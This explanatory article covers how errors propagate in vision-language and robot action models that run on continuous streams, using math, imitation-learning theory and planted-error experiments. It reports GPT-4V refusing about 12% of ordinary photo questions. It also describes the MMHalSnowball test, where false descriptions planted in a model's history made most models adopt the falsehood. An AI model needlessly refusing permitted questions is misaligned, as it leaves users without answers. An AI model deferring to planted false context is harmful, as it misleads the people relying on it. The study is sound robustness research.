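# Error propagation in vision-language models running on continuous video and sensor streams

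## How an early mistake can reach a later step

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained to output robot or vehicle actions. Most benchmarks give a VLM finished material, such as a photograph or a whole clip, and require one answer. In many practical uses, the model instead receives a stream, meaning frames or sensor readings that arrive in order, and it cannot see future ones. *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists video-call assistants, live commentary, surveillance and robots among these uses.

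A model running on a stream has already produced outputs by the time it processes each new frame, and some of them will be wrong. Error propagation means that an earlier error makes a later error more likely than it would otherwise have been. The comparison matters because a long run of mistakes can also occur without propagation.

Suppose a kitchen robot is told to fill a pot with water, set it on the hob and switch the hob on. The pot is beside the sink, empty. At second 3, sunlight glints off the bottom of the pot, and the model mistakes the glint for water.

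### One step of a streaming system

When a frame arrives, a vision encoder, which is a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, divides it into patches and converts each patch into a visual token, a unit that the language model can process alongside words. *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (Cui, Geng et al., 2026) uses a 14 by 14 grid, so each frame yields 196 tokens. The language model processes these tokens and stores the intermediate results, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again at the next step. The frame is now part of the history, which is the set of earlier inputs and outputs still in the model's context when it answers. The model then produces its output, which may be a sentence, an action or a marker for silence.

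Yao and colleagues write the step as a formula:

$$a_t = f(H_{t-1}, \tau_t, v_t, q_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the newest segment of video, typically one second long, $\tau_t$ is its timestamp, $q_t$ is whatever the user has just asked (usually nothing) and $H_{t-1}$ is the history so far. The answer $a_t$ becomes part of the history, so the next answer depends on it. If the kitchen robot's model outputs "the pot is full" at second 3, that sentence is part of its input at second 4, along with a new picture of the pot.

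The system cannot keep its full history indefinitely, because every frame adds tokens to the cache. It also cannot choose a few evenly spaced frames in advance because, as *Going Down Memory Lane* (2026) points out, nobody knows how long the stream will last. Designers therefore add a memory, which is a stored summary, note or compressed state that remains after the raw frames are gone. In the design of Yao and colleagues, the most recent 200 seconds stay in visual form. A separate program condenses each older 200-second stretch into a short text, then merges every five of these texts into an even shorter one. The memory has room for 42 merged texts, so it reaches back about twelve hours, nearly all of it stored as text. The model can no longer check the original frames for anything the summary got wrong or left out. Cui and colleagues make this a rule of their test, so a system cannot recover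 anything it has evicted from memory.

A robot goes through much the same step. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for household tasks in which a high-level model reads the goal, the current view and a running note in plain English, then writes the next subtask and a new version of the note. A low-level model takes that subtask, along with the last several seconds of camera frames and joint angles, and outputs movements. Each version of the note therefore starts from the previous one. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar split and says the aim is for the robot to move to the next stage only once the view supports the claim that the current stage is complete. The robot with the pot goes wrong at this point, because it marks "fill the pot" as done in its note after seeing only a glint.

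Cameras supply only part of the input to robots and vehicles. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the readings from a robot's own body: the position, velocity and effort of each joint, the position and orientation of the hand, the opening of the gripper and the force it applies. Vehicles may carry radar, which measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses to build a three-dimensional point cloud. A microphone supplies audio. All of these are streams in the sense above, but they may update at different rates. In *πR²* (2026), for example, the joint readings refresh at every tick of the controller, while the visual features update more slowly and lag behind. Different sensors can also contradict one another, which can reveal a mistake. For example, if the robot has wrongly identified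 an empty pot as full of water, the effort in its arm joints when it lifts the pot will be far lower than a full pot would require.

### Through information and through the world

Suppose a cloud passes at second 4 and the glint disappears. The picture now shows bare metal, but the note still lists the pot as full, and the next version of the note repeats the error. In this information route, the error travels in the model's own text, in a stored note or in cached frames. The cache holds the model's encoding of the frame from second 3, made at that time, and the system reuses it without recomputing it even when a later frame resolves the ambiguity.

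A model can also err more often because its history contains its own earlier errors, an effect called self-conditioning. The later errors need not involve the same object. A history full of inaccurate descriptions may make another inaccurate description more likely, whatever it describes.

An early mistake can affect later steps even if the robot has no memory and decides afresh from each frame. At second 3 it still mistakes the empty pot for a full one, so it carries the pot past the tap to the hob and turns on the heat. At second 8 it correctly sees that the pot is empty, but the pot is now over a hot ring and a metre from the tap, a situation the robot may never have met in training. The early error affects this later step because it changed the physical scene. The same is true if the arm knocks over a cup on the way, or if a car drifts half a lane to the left. Deleting every note and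 cached frame would not undo these changes.

In most robots, mistakes can spread by both routes, and each route can reinforce the other. The robot puts the pot on the hot hob because of the false note that it has something in it. Pots on hot hobs usually do, so the changed scene makes the note look more plausible than before.

### Errors with a repeated cause

Suppose that instead of a glint, a smear of grease on the lens makes the pot look full in every frame. The model is wrong every second from second 3 to second 60, the same run of errors that a copied note would produce. But if someone erases the robot's history at second 10, the model is wrong again at second 11, because each error comes from the dirty lens rather than from an earlier error.

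ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of an international safety standard for vehicle electronics, distinguishes cascading failures from common cause failures. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. In a common cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail. These definitions can be applied to a model running on a stream by treating its successive steps as the elements.

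Economists faced the same problem in explaining why people who have been unemployed once are more likely to be unemployed again. Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) sets out two explanations. Unemployment may change a person's later chances, which is called true state dependence. Or people may differ in some lasting, unmeasured way, so that the past spell only reveals who was already at risk, which is called spurious state dependence. Heckman illustrated both with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball stands for unemployment. If each person's urn has a different, fixed mix, past red balls predict future ones even though no draw changes the urn, as with the greasy lens. If every red ball drawn adds more red balls to the urn, the draws change what follows, as the false note does.

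Heckman's urns include a harder case, in which someone replaces part of the contents after every draw, whatever the outcome. Past draws still predict later ones, but less well as the time between them grows. Slowly changing evening light over a kitchen counter would have the same effect on a robot's errors. They would cluster in time and the correlation would fade, as if a mistake had propagated for a while and then worn off. Correlation between neighbouring errors is therefore weak evidence of propagation, even when it declines steadily as the errors get further apart.

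Comparing two runs that differ only in the early error shows whether that error affected the later step. An experimenter can keep the robot, the lens and the frames the same, change the note at second 3 from "full" to "empty", and check whether the model does better at second 10. The experimenter can also start from a run without the mistake and add one, called a planted error, to the history, the memory or the scene. Its location determines which route the experiment tests. A false sentence in the note tests the information route, while moving the pot to the hob tests the route through the world.

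*Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026) uses the term more loosely. It calls models twice in sequence and labels every case where both answers are wrong a "propagation error". Some of those cases may well be propagation, but others could occur because the recording was hard to make out both times.

The two patterns can also combine. If the robot acts on its false note and splashes sauce on its own camera, the dirty lens becomes a repeated cause of all the errors that follow. Under the comparison, these errors still correctly count as propagation, because the lens would be clean without the first mistake.

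### What can become of an error

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) stress that many errors never affect the service a system delivers. They distinguish the fault (the cause), the error (the incorrect part of the system's state) and the failure (the point at which the service departs from what it should be). In the kitchen example, the glint is the fault, the false note is the error and driving past the tap is the failure. If the task had been to wipe the counter, the note could have stayed false all day without causing a failure.

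When an error does matter, it can develop in several ways. In the table, the pot stays empty throughout, and the glint is gone by second 4.

| Second | The robot's note | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "The pot is full." | Original error |
| 6 | "The pot is full." | Persistence |
| 9 | "Filling is done. Switch on the hob." | Compounding |
| 15 | "The pot is empty and needs water." | Correction |
| 21 | "The pot is full." | Recurrence |
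| 30 | "The pot is on the hob." | Omission |

Persistence is when an error continues at later steps after its original cause has gone. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which studies written memory in text-only agents, defines it a little more broadly, as an incorrect claim that continues across successive updates. The narrower definition used here excludes errors from the greasy lens, because the lens is still causing them. Compounding is when an error causes different or larger errors, such as heating a dry pot.

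Correction can mean a return to the right answer or to a workable state, and one can happen without the other. At second 15 the note is right again, but the hob is still on under an empty pot, so the kitchen won't be in a workable state until the robot deals with that.

Recurrence is the return of an error after it has been corrected. Archived frames can cause this. Some systems move old cache entries to disk and fetch them when they seem relevant to a question, so a question about water in the pot could bring back the glint from second 3.

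In an omission, the system stops mentioning the error without correcting it. Choi and colleagues note that the absence of a false claim is not evidence that the right one has replaced it. They also keep a class for claims too vague to judge, which would include a note like "the pot is ready". A test that only searches the notes for the false sentence would pass both omissions and vague claims. Forgetting is not a safe fix either, because an update that discards history can remove true facts the task still needs along with the error.

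The recovery rate is the share of errors, or of disturbed runs, that end in correction, and it means little unless the denominator is stated. Suppose that in 100 runs with a glint, the model writes a false note in 40, and in 30 of those the robot still fills the pot properly. The recovery rate is 75% of errors but 30% of disturbed runs. If the other 60 runs also go well, the success rate is 90%.

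### Recorded tests, closed loops and action chunks

An open-loop test uses recorded data, so the model's outputs do not change what it sees next. For example, a tester plays a video of someone cooking and asks at second 10 whether there is water in the pot. The frame at second 11 is the same whatever the model answers, so a wrong answer cannot cause later errors by changing the scene. If the tester also clears the context before each question, a wrong answer cannot affect later answers through the context either, and the score measures only how often the model misreads a single moment.

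In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it sees next, either in a simulator or in a real kitchen. A rollout is one complete closed-loop run from a starting state, and it might end with the water boiling, with a burnt pot or when time runs out. An early error can reach a later step by either route, which is closer to real use, but a failed rollout alone does not show which route the error took, or whether any early error reached a later step at all.

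Robots complicate this because they don't look before every movement. A VLA commonly predicts several actions at once, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the model looks again. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) distinguishes the number of actions predicted (the prediction horizon) from the number carried out before a new chunk takes over (the execution horizon). The execution horizon is often about half the prediction horizon. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of a chunk of 50 actions run at 50 per second, which lasts one second. If the kitchen robot runs the whole chunk and the model misreads the image at second 3, the error affects the arm until second 4, even if the glint vanishes just after the image is taken. With an execution horizon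 of 25, the robot could change course half a second earlier.

Looking more often requires more computation and creates more joins between separately generated chunks, according to *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026). At a join, the arm can jerk if the old chunk was moving the pot over the kettle and the new one moves it around the kettle. Fifty wrong movements in one chunk, all based on a single look, are better counted as one error with a repeated effect than as a chain in which each movement caused the next.

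Robotics papers such as *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) use "open-loop" in a second sense, for the later actions of a chunk, which the robot carries out using an increasingly outdated observation. A closed-loop test of a robot can therefore contain many short open-loop stretches, when the model has not yet seen how the world has changed.

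## What the mathematics predicts about accumulating errors

The simplest model of a long run leaves propagation out altogether. It assumes that a system gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and that one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of reaching step $t$ without an error is then $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the horizon, the number of steps at which the chance of a clean run has fallen to a chosen level $s$:

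$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At $p = 0.99$, the chance of a clean run drops to half after 69 steps, which is just over a minute at one step per second. At $p = 0.999$, it takes 693 steps, or about eleven and a half minutes. Sinha and colleagues conclude that accuracy gains that look minor on a short benchmark can matter a great deal on a long task. The horizon also shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. If 95% of runs must be clean, the horizon is 5 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 51 at $p = 0.999$.

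Yann LeCun used the same arithmetic in a 2023 post to argue that language models, which produce text one token at a time, are doomed on long outputs. Sinha and colleagues are more careful and offer the formula only as an illustration. The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself. But if errors are independent, an early error does not affect whether a later step is wrong, and $p^t$ falls only because a longer run has more chances to fail. The success rate would therefore decline with task length even if errors did not propagate.

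### Errors that end

For a VLM that watches a kitchen all day, the fraction of time it is wrong and the length of each run of errors matter more than whether it ever makes a mistake. A two-state Markov chain, in which the probabilities at the next step depend only on the current state, models both. When the VLM is right, it goes wrong at the next step with probability $a$, the onset rate. When it is wrong, it returns to the right answer at the next step with probability $r$, the recovery rate. This rate is measured per wrong step, so $r = 0.5$ means that a right step follows half of all wrong ones.

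If $w_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is wrong, then

$$w_{t+1} = (1-r)\,w_t + a\,(1-w_t)$$

In the long run, errors end as often as they start, so $rw = a(1-w)$ and the share of wrong steps, $w$, settles at $a/(a+r)$. An error lasts $1/r$ steps on average. The table uses $a = 0.02$ and starts from a correct answer.

| $r$ | Average length of an error | Chance of being wrong at step 100 | Long-run share of wrong steps |
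|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.02 | 50 steps | 49% | 50% |
| 0 | No end | 87% | 100% |

The chance of completing the first 100 steps without an error is 13% in every row, because $r$ only matters after an error has occurred. The formula $p^t$ therefore gives the same value for a model whose errors each last two seconds and for one that never recovers from its first error.

The long-run share can also mislead because it does not show how long errors last. With $a = 0.002$ and $r = 0.05$, the VLM is again wrong 3.8% of the time, but each error lasts 20 steps on average. An alarm that waits for ten further seconds of the same answer would ignore almost all errors when they average two seconds, but would go off for about 60% of them when they average 20 seconds.

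Errors are independent when $r = 1 - a$, because the chance of being wrong is then the same after a right step as after a wrong one. When $r is smaller than $1 - a$, errors cluster. In the top row of the table, the model is wrong 50% of the time after a wrong step and 2% of the time after a right one. A log of right and wrong answers is enough to estimate $a$ and $r$, but these estimates, like any correlation between neighbouring errors, do not identify the cause.

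### Errors that breed errors

The onset rate in the chain stays the same however badly the run has gone. Self-conditioning would make it rise. An appendix to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, contains a simple model of this for text-only reasoning. Let $q_t$ be the chance of failure at step $t$, $\bar q$ the chance when every earlier step was right, and $c$ the amount that each earlier error adds:

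$$q_t \approx \bar q + c \sum_{j<t} q_j$$

Subtracting one step's equation from the next leaves $q_{t+1} \approx (1+c)\,q_t$, so

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, the failure rate is 1% at the first step, 10% at step 25 and 97% at step 49. At step 50 it reaches 107%, which is impossible for a probability, and Liu and colleagues restrict the approximation to values below one. They did not fit $\bar q$ or $c$ to any data. They also note that if some steps are harder than others, the failure rate need not climb steadily even when $c$ is positive. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors do reduce accuracy in at least some language models, with accuracy falling as they put more errors into the history, but this does not establish that the failure rate grows exponentially.

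The recurrence also assumes that every error stays in context at full strength forever. If an error can instead influence only the next $L$ steps, the failure rate levels off at $\bar q/(1-cL)$, provided that $cL$ is below one. With the same $\bar q$ and $c$ as before, it levels off at 2% when $L = 5$ and never levels off when $L$ is 10 or more. The product $cL$ is the average number of further errors that each error directly causes, like the reproduction number of an epidemic. A text memory that preserves a false sentence for hours greatly increases $L$.

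A system can try to avoid storing errors by checking each result first and producing another candidate if the check fails. Liu and colleagues show that allowing more attempts makes the system less likely to run out of tries but doesn't make the accepted results more reliable, because the same share of them is still wrong. If that share is $\alpha$, the chance that $N$ stored results are all correct can be as low as $(1-\alpha)^N$ even with unlimited tries, which has the same form as $p^t$. A guaranteed 95% chance of 100 correct results in a row requires that fewer than about one in 1,950 accepted results be wrong.

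### A few decisive tokens

All of these models treat every step alike, and Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to exactly that. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. The others follow from grammar, stock phrases or what the text has already established, and get easier to predict as the context grows. So they split an output of $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens, with error rate $e_{\text{key}}$, and the rest, with a much lower rate $e_{\text{non}}$:

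$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If $e_{\text{non}}$ is close to zero, reliability depends mainly on how $k$ grows with $n$. If $k$ grows like the logarithm of $n$, reliability falls only as a power of $n$. If $k$ grows like the square root of $n$, reliability falls faster than that, but still more slowly than exponentially. If a task needs a fixed number of key decisions, reliability stops falling once the model has made them.

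The weak point is the claim that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. If key tokens stayed at 9% of the total, $k$ would equal $0.09n$ and the decay would still be exponential, though much slower. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and no errors elsewhere, the chance of an error-free output would fall to half after 766 tokens, compared with 69 if every token had that error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that their framework synthesizes other people's findings, and that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

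Their picture does suit video in one respect. Little happens in most seconds of a kitchen recording, while a few show whether the pot was filled. They also expect the text after a key error to stay consistent with that error, which is propagation by the information route. A fixed ceiling on $k$ is harder to believe for a stream, because answering one question may take a bounded number of decisions, but a model processing video from a camera that runs all day has to keep making new ones.

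### Learning to act from demonstrations

For robots, the theory has to include how a wrong action changes the scene. Much of it concerns behaviour cloning, in which a model learns from recorded demonstrations to predict what an expert did in each situation. Problems begin when the robot's small mistakes lead it into situations the expert never encountered.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra loss from behaviour cloning grows at most with the square of the task length $H$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the robot chooses a different action from the expert in a situation the expert would have reached, and each wrong step adds at most 1 to the loss. The robot first departs from the expert at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. After that, training does not guarantee correct actions, so the robot may be wrong at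 every remaining step. Adding up these losses gives at most $\varepsilon H(H+1)/2$, which is at most $\varepsilon H^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the robot can take an average of about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200. This is the pessimistic row of the two-state table, where $r = 0$.

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, addresses the missing guarantee. The robot acts on its own policy, an expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there, and the robot retrains on the old and new data together. These steps then repeat. The empty pot on the hot ring now enters the training set with the label "switch off the hob". If the expert can recover from any single wrong action with limited added loss, the total loss grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$. This condition matters because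 some mistakes, such as burning a pot, can't be undone. DAgger also needs a person who can keep supplying labels while the robot is still bad at the task.

The results are even better for discrete actions, such as words or moves on a board. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the length of the task may not hurt performance, even without DAgger's extra labels, if the model is trained with log-loss, which penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the expert's choice.

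*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains why this does not carry over to robot arms. Both the quadratic bound and the log-loss result need the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A model can do that when choosing between left and right, but if the expert moves the hand 3.172 cm and the model moves it 3.171 cm, the match fails. In one example, a learner gets within $1/n$ of a smooth function after $n$ noiseless samples and still almost never hits the exact value. That puts $\varepsilon$ at 1, so the quadratic bound permits any outcome. Rounding each movement to a token, as some VLAs do, makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding introduces a small deviation that may grow.

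### How a small deviation can grow exponentially

Simchowitz and colleagues then show how badly errors can grow even in a setting that looks very easy. The state $x_t$ (say, the position and speed of an arm) and the action $u_t$ determine the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. The learner receives $n$ perfect demonstrations but does not know $f$ and cannot practise. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that its actions vary gently with the state. The physics is stable both without control and under the expert's control, so the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially, as with a weight on a damped spring.

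They also require the learner's policy to be smooth and to depend only on the current state, with any randomness the same in every state. Under these conditions, there are tasks on which a learner can achieve a small error $\varepsilon_n$ on the expert's states, but every such policy can suffer an error of order $1.05^H \varepsilon_n$, up to a ceiling, when it acts over $H$ steps. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result covers any method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning.

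Steering a boat illustrates the idea behind the proof. Pushing a tiller to the left turns the boat right, while turning a wheel to the left turns it left. A learner who has only watched an expert hold a perfect course has never seen anyone correct a drift, so the learner cannot tell which control the boat has.

The mathematical version has two systems, A and B, and two directions of movement. The demonstrations contain movement in only one direction, in which the two systems behave identically and so do the two experts. In the other direction the experts stay exactly at zero, so the demonstrations don't show how they would correct a deviation.

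Half the demonstrations begin in a separate region, where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state and brings the system to zero in one step. The learner can only approximate that function, so it ends up about $\varepsilon_n$ away from zero.

Suppose it responds with an action of $g$ times the deviation. With one typical setting of the construction, each step then multiplies the deviation by $1.2 + g$ in system A and by $-0.95 + g$ in system B:

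| Response $g$ | Factor per step in A | Factor per step in B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0 | −2.15 |
| −0.125 | 1.075 | −1.075 |
| 0 | 1.2 | −0.95 |
| 0.95 | 2.15 | 0 |

A deviation shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, and no value of $g$ achieves that in both systems. Even with the best compromise, $g = -0.125$, the deviation grows by 7.5% per step and is more than a thousand times larger after 100 steps.

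In system A, $g = 0$ fails even though the physics is stable when left alone. A deviation causes movement in the demonstrated direction, and that movement pushes the deviation back. The expert's action cancels this push, which is safe because the expert also corrects deviations directly. A learner that copies only the visible part of this behaviour removes the natural damping, and the demonstrations don't show what should replace it. If it did nothing, it would stay stable but would not imitate the expert.

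Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the construction. As training went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the error in execution rose, so anyone choosing a model by its error on recorded data would have picked the worse one. Random actions did better in the end than every learned policy, because the physics kept damping their effects.

For systems that are unstable without control, like a broom balanced on a palm, their result is harsher. The factor can be $2^H$, and with enough dimensions, no policy can avoid it by using memory or randomness. These worst-case results prove that such tasks exist, but they don't show whether filling a pot is one of them.

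### Ways to stop the growth

When the physics is stable, relaxing the restrictions on the policy can help. In a one-dimensional version of the puzzle, each step multiplies the deviation by either 2 or −2, and the learner doesn't know the sign. It can subtract twice the deviation at one step and add twice the deviation at the next. One of these actions will cancel the deviation, after at most fourfold growth. A policy with access to its history can work out the sign by comparing its last action with what followed, so the same history that carries old errors forward can also help correct them.

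Randomness that varies with the state also works, because a policy that chooses between the two responses with equal probability cancels the deviation half the time. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise in several passes, have this kind of randomness. In the simulations they outperformed ordinary behaviour cloning, and running their actions in chunks improved them further.

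*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why chunks help. The model can amplify a deviation only when it takes a new observation. While the robot carries out a chunk, the model does not react to the deviation, and stable physics keeps shrinking it. If each observation triples the deviation and each step in between removes 10% of what is left, a chunk of 11 steps leaves the deviation slightly smaller than it started, because $3 \times 0.9^{11} \approx 0.94$.

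The theorem's required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of constants describing the system and the policy. For chunks longer than that, the error in execution is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. This guarantee holds only if the robot carries out the whole chunk, so it doesn't cover a robot that predicts 50 actions and replans after the first.

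The theorem's guarantee also fails if the physics is unstable when left alone. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that executing longer chunks helped an arm hang up a tool but ruined a running robot's performance. Arms often meet the stability condition because the model sends target positions to a fast low-level controller, which pulls the hand towards each target and damps any disturbance. The theorem also requires the learned policy to be stable on some imagined version of the physics, which need not resemble the real one. Nothing in ordinary training enforces this condition, and Zhang and colleagues leave that problem open.

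When the physics is unstable, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's commands before they reach the motors, but record the clean commands as the correct ones. The noise knocks the robot off course, so the data include the expert's recoveries. The robot moves furthest in the directions where the system amplifies the noise, so the most dangerous directions get the most coverage.

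The method adds noise to only half of the demonstrations, because a model trained only on disturbed runs learns a slightly wrong path. If the physics is smooth and the expert can recover from disturbances, the bound on execution error grows in proportion to task length instead of exponentially. In one simulated running task, the method needed only one round of data collection to do about as well as DAgger. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth when the demonstrations are already varied enough to surround the expert's usual path.

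### Where a deployed VLM breaks the assumptions

The independence assumption is the first to fail, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and so errors come in runs. In the two-state chain with $a = 0.02$ and $r = 0.5$, the average accuracy is 96.2%. Putting that figure into $p^t$ gives a 2% chance of 100 clean steps, whereas the chain, starting from a right answer, gives 13%, because clustered errors leave longer clean stretches. An engineer who takes $p$ from a benchmark average and raises it to the power of $t$ will underestimate the chance of a long clean run and learn nothing about how long the bad stretches last.

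The imitation results assume that the policy receives the true state of the world and makes only small errors in its actions. A VLA has to infer the state from pixels, and its errors in doing so can be large. If it mistakes an empty pot for a full one, its hand may still follow the path to the hob with millimetre accuracy. Stable physics doesn't correct this kind of error, because it will settle the arm smoothly over the wrong place, and a long chunk delays the next observation. Chunking theory addresses drift in the movement but not errors in perceiving the scene.

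The $1.05^H$ result also does not transfer directly to a VLA that keeps a history or samples its actions from a diffusion model, because the result's restrictions exclude those policies. Their errors may still grow exponentially when the physics is unstable. The imitation bounds are of little use for a VLM that only describes what it sees, because its descriptions have no physical effect unless someone acts on them.

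Holding $r$ constant may be the most misleading assumption. Correction depends on evidence, and the design of Yao and colleagues keeps only text from anything older than 200 seconds. Take $a = r = 0.02$ per second, and suppose that $r$ drops to zero once the frames are gone because no evidence remains to correct a false note. About 1.8% of errors would last beyond 200 seconds ($0.98^{200}$) and become permanent. Errors would start roughly 36 times an hour, so the system would have close to an even chance of acquiring a permanent error within the first hour and would almost certainly have one within twelve. A chain with constant $r$ would instead predict a steady 50% of wrong steps.

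## Errors planted in the model's history or memory

The recovery rates in those calculations were assumptions, but an experimenter can measure a model's recovery rate by planting errors and counting how often the model recovers. In the simplest version of the two-run comparison, the model answers the same question about the same picture twice, once with a clean history and once with one that contains a false statement about the picture.

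Planting a false statement makes the history longer, and extra text can lower accuracy whatever its content, so the comparison should also include a run with harmless text of similar length. Many models also generate text partly at random and may give different answers to the same question, so the test needs more than a few questions.

### A false description of a photograph

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran this experiment on VLMs that are now outdated. A hallucination here is a statement that the picture contradicts. It snowballs if it leads the model to make a false claim that the model would otherwise have avoided. Their test, MMHalSnowball, has 4,973 questions about photographs.

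The photographs and many of the questions come from GQA, a public dataset with known answers. ChatGPT wrote a wrong answer to each question, then a description of the photograph that supported it. The experimenters put this description into the history as if the model had written it, then asked the question. They also asked each question with only the photograph in context. Three people checked 400 of the examples and found that the planted answer conflicted with the right one in about 99% of them.

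Zhong and colleagues use two measures, both limited to questions that the model answers correctly with a clean history. The flip rate is the share of these questions on which the model switches to the planted answer. The weak flip rate is the share on which its answer is no longer correct, whether or not it gives the planted one. In the table, 7B and 13B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

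| Model | Accuracy, clean history | Accuracy, false description | Flip rate | Weak flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 71.2% | 15.0% | 78.2% | 81.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 72.1% | 14.7% | 78.2% | 81.5% |
| CogVLM | 75.2% | 2.6% | 93.1% | 96.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9% | 20.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4V | 60.5% | 52.0% | 23.3% | 27.7% |

When a false description was planted earlier in the conversation, LLaVA-1.5 7B switched to the planted answer on nearly four in five of the questions it had answered correctly without it, even though the photograph was included in both cases. The 13B version did no better. GPT-4V did far better, and some of its replies explicitly corrected the false description.

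GPT-4V's 8.5-point drop in accuracy understates how much the false descriptions affected it, because comparing the two accuracies shows only the net change. Its weak flip rate of 27.7% means that right answers worth almost 17 points became wrong, so wrong answers worth about 8 points must have become right. Zhong and colleagues report that GPT-4V often refused to answer, especially with a clean history, where it refused about 12% of questions. Some of the gain probably came from questions that it refused with the clean history but answered with the false descriptions.

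How much damage a false description did depended on its subject. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B:

| Kind of hallucination | Content of the false description | Accuracy, clean history | Accuracy, false description | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A visible object misidentified or missing | 60.8% | 9.2% | 79.3% |
| Attribute | A wrong colour, shape, size or action | 56.0% | 10.2% | 78.9% |
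| Relation | An object in the wrong place or wrongly linked to another | 83.8% | 38.1% | 57.1% |
| Imagination | An extra object, such as a tree behind a bird | 81.7% | 1.1% | 98.8% |

The imagination questions all ask whether some object is in the picture, and the right answer is always no. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the near-total failure happens because these models generally tend to say yes. But LLaVA answered 82% of the questions correctly when nothing in its history mentioned the object. A security camera system that reports whether anyone is in a room has to answer the same kind of question.

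Zhong and colleagues replaced the false description with other text to separate the effect of the false content from that of a longer history. An exchange unrelated to the details of the picture lowered LLaVA 7B's accuracy from 71.2% to 65.4%, so extra text explains at most about 6 points of the 56-point fall. A true description raised accuracy to 89.3%. The model therefore relied heavily on the description whether it was true or false. The comparison leaves out GPT-4V, so its smaller fall cannot be broken down in the same way.

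### Giving the picture more weight

Zhong and colleagues also tried to reduce the flips without retraining the models. Their method, residual visual decoding, scores every candidate for the next token twice, once with the conversation history and once without it, and mixes the two scores:

$$\text{score}(y) = \alpha\,\ell(y \mid v, x) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid v, h, x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for token $y$, $v$ is the picture, $x$ is the current question and $h$ is the history. With $\alpha = 1$ the history has no influence. Some questions, such as "what did I ask you earlier?", need the history, so the method sets $\alpha$ afresh each time. It compares the model's predictions with and without the picture. If they differ a lot, the question is probably about the picture, and the method raises $\alpha$.

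For LLaVA 7B, this method raised accuracy after a false description from 15.0% to 32.8% and cut the flip rate from 78.2% to 53.5%. To check that the model could still use its history, the experimenters hid a six-digit number in the conversation and asked the model to pick it from three options. Accuracy on this task fell only from 92.8% to 91.5%. A more aggressive version of the method raised accuracy on the picture questions to 59.4%, but accuracy on the hidden number fell to 49.9%. Simply telling the model to answer from the image slightly lowered accuracy on the picture questions, from 15.0% to 13.4%.

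Even the gentle version left more than half of the flips in place, and the aggressive one made the history much less useful. The trade-off is worse on a stream, because the current frame may not contain the answer. If the user asks whether anyone filled the pot ten minutes ago, giving that frame more weight would only suppress the notes that do contain it.

### A running sum with wrong answers in its history

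MMHalSnowball tests whether a model repeats one particular falsehood. Sinha and colleagues used a text-only task to test newer models for the broader effect of self-conditioning.

The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the experimenter gives one word, and the model looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total. No step requires planning or outside knowledge. All the models in the main experiment, except two with 4 billion parameters, were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error.

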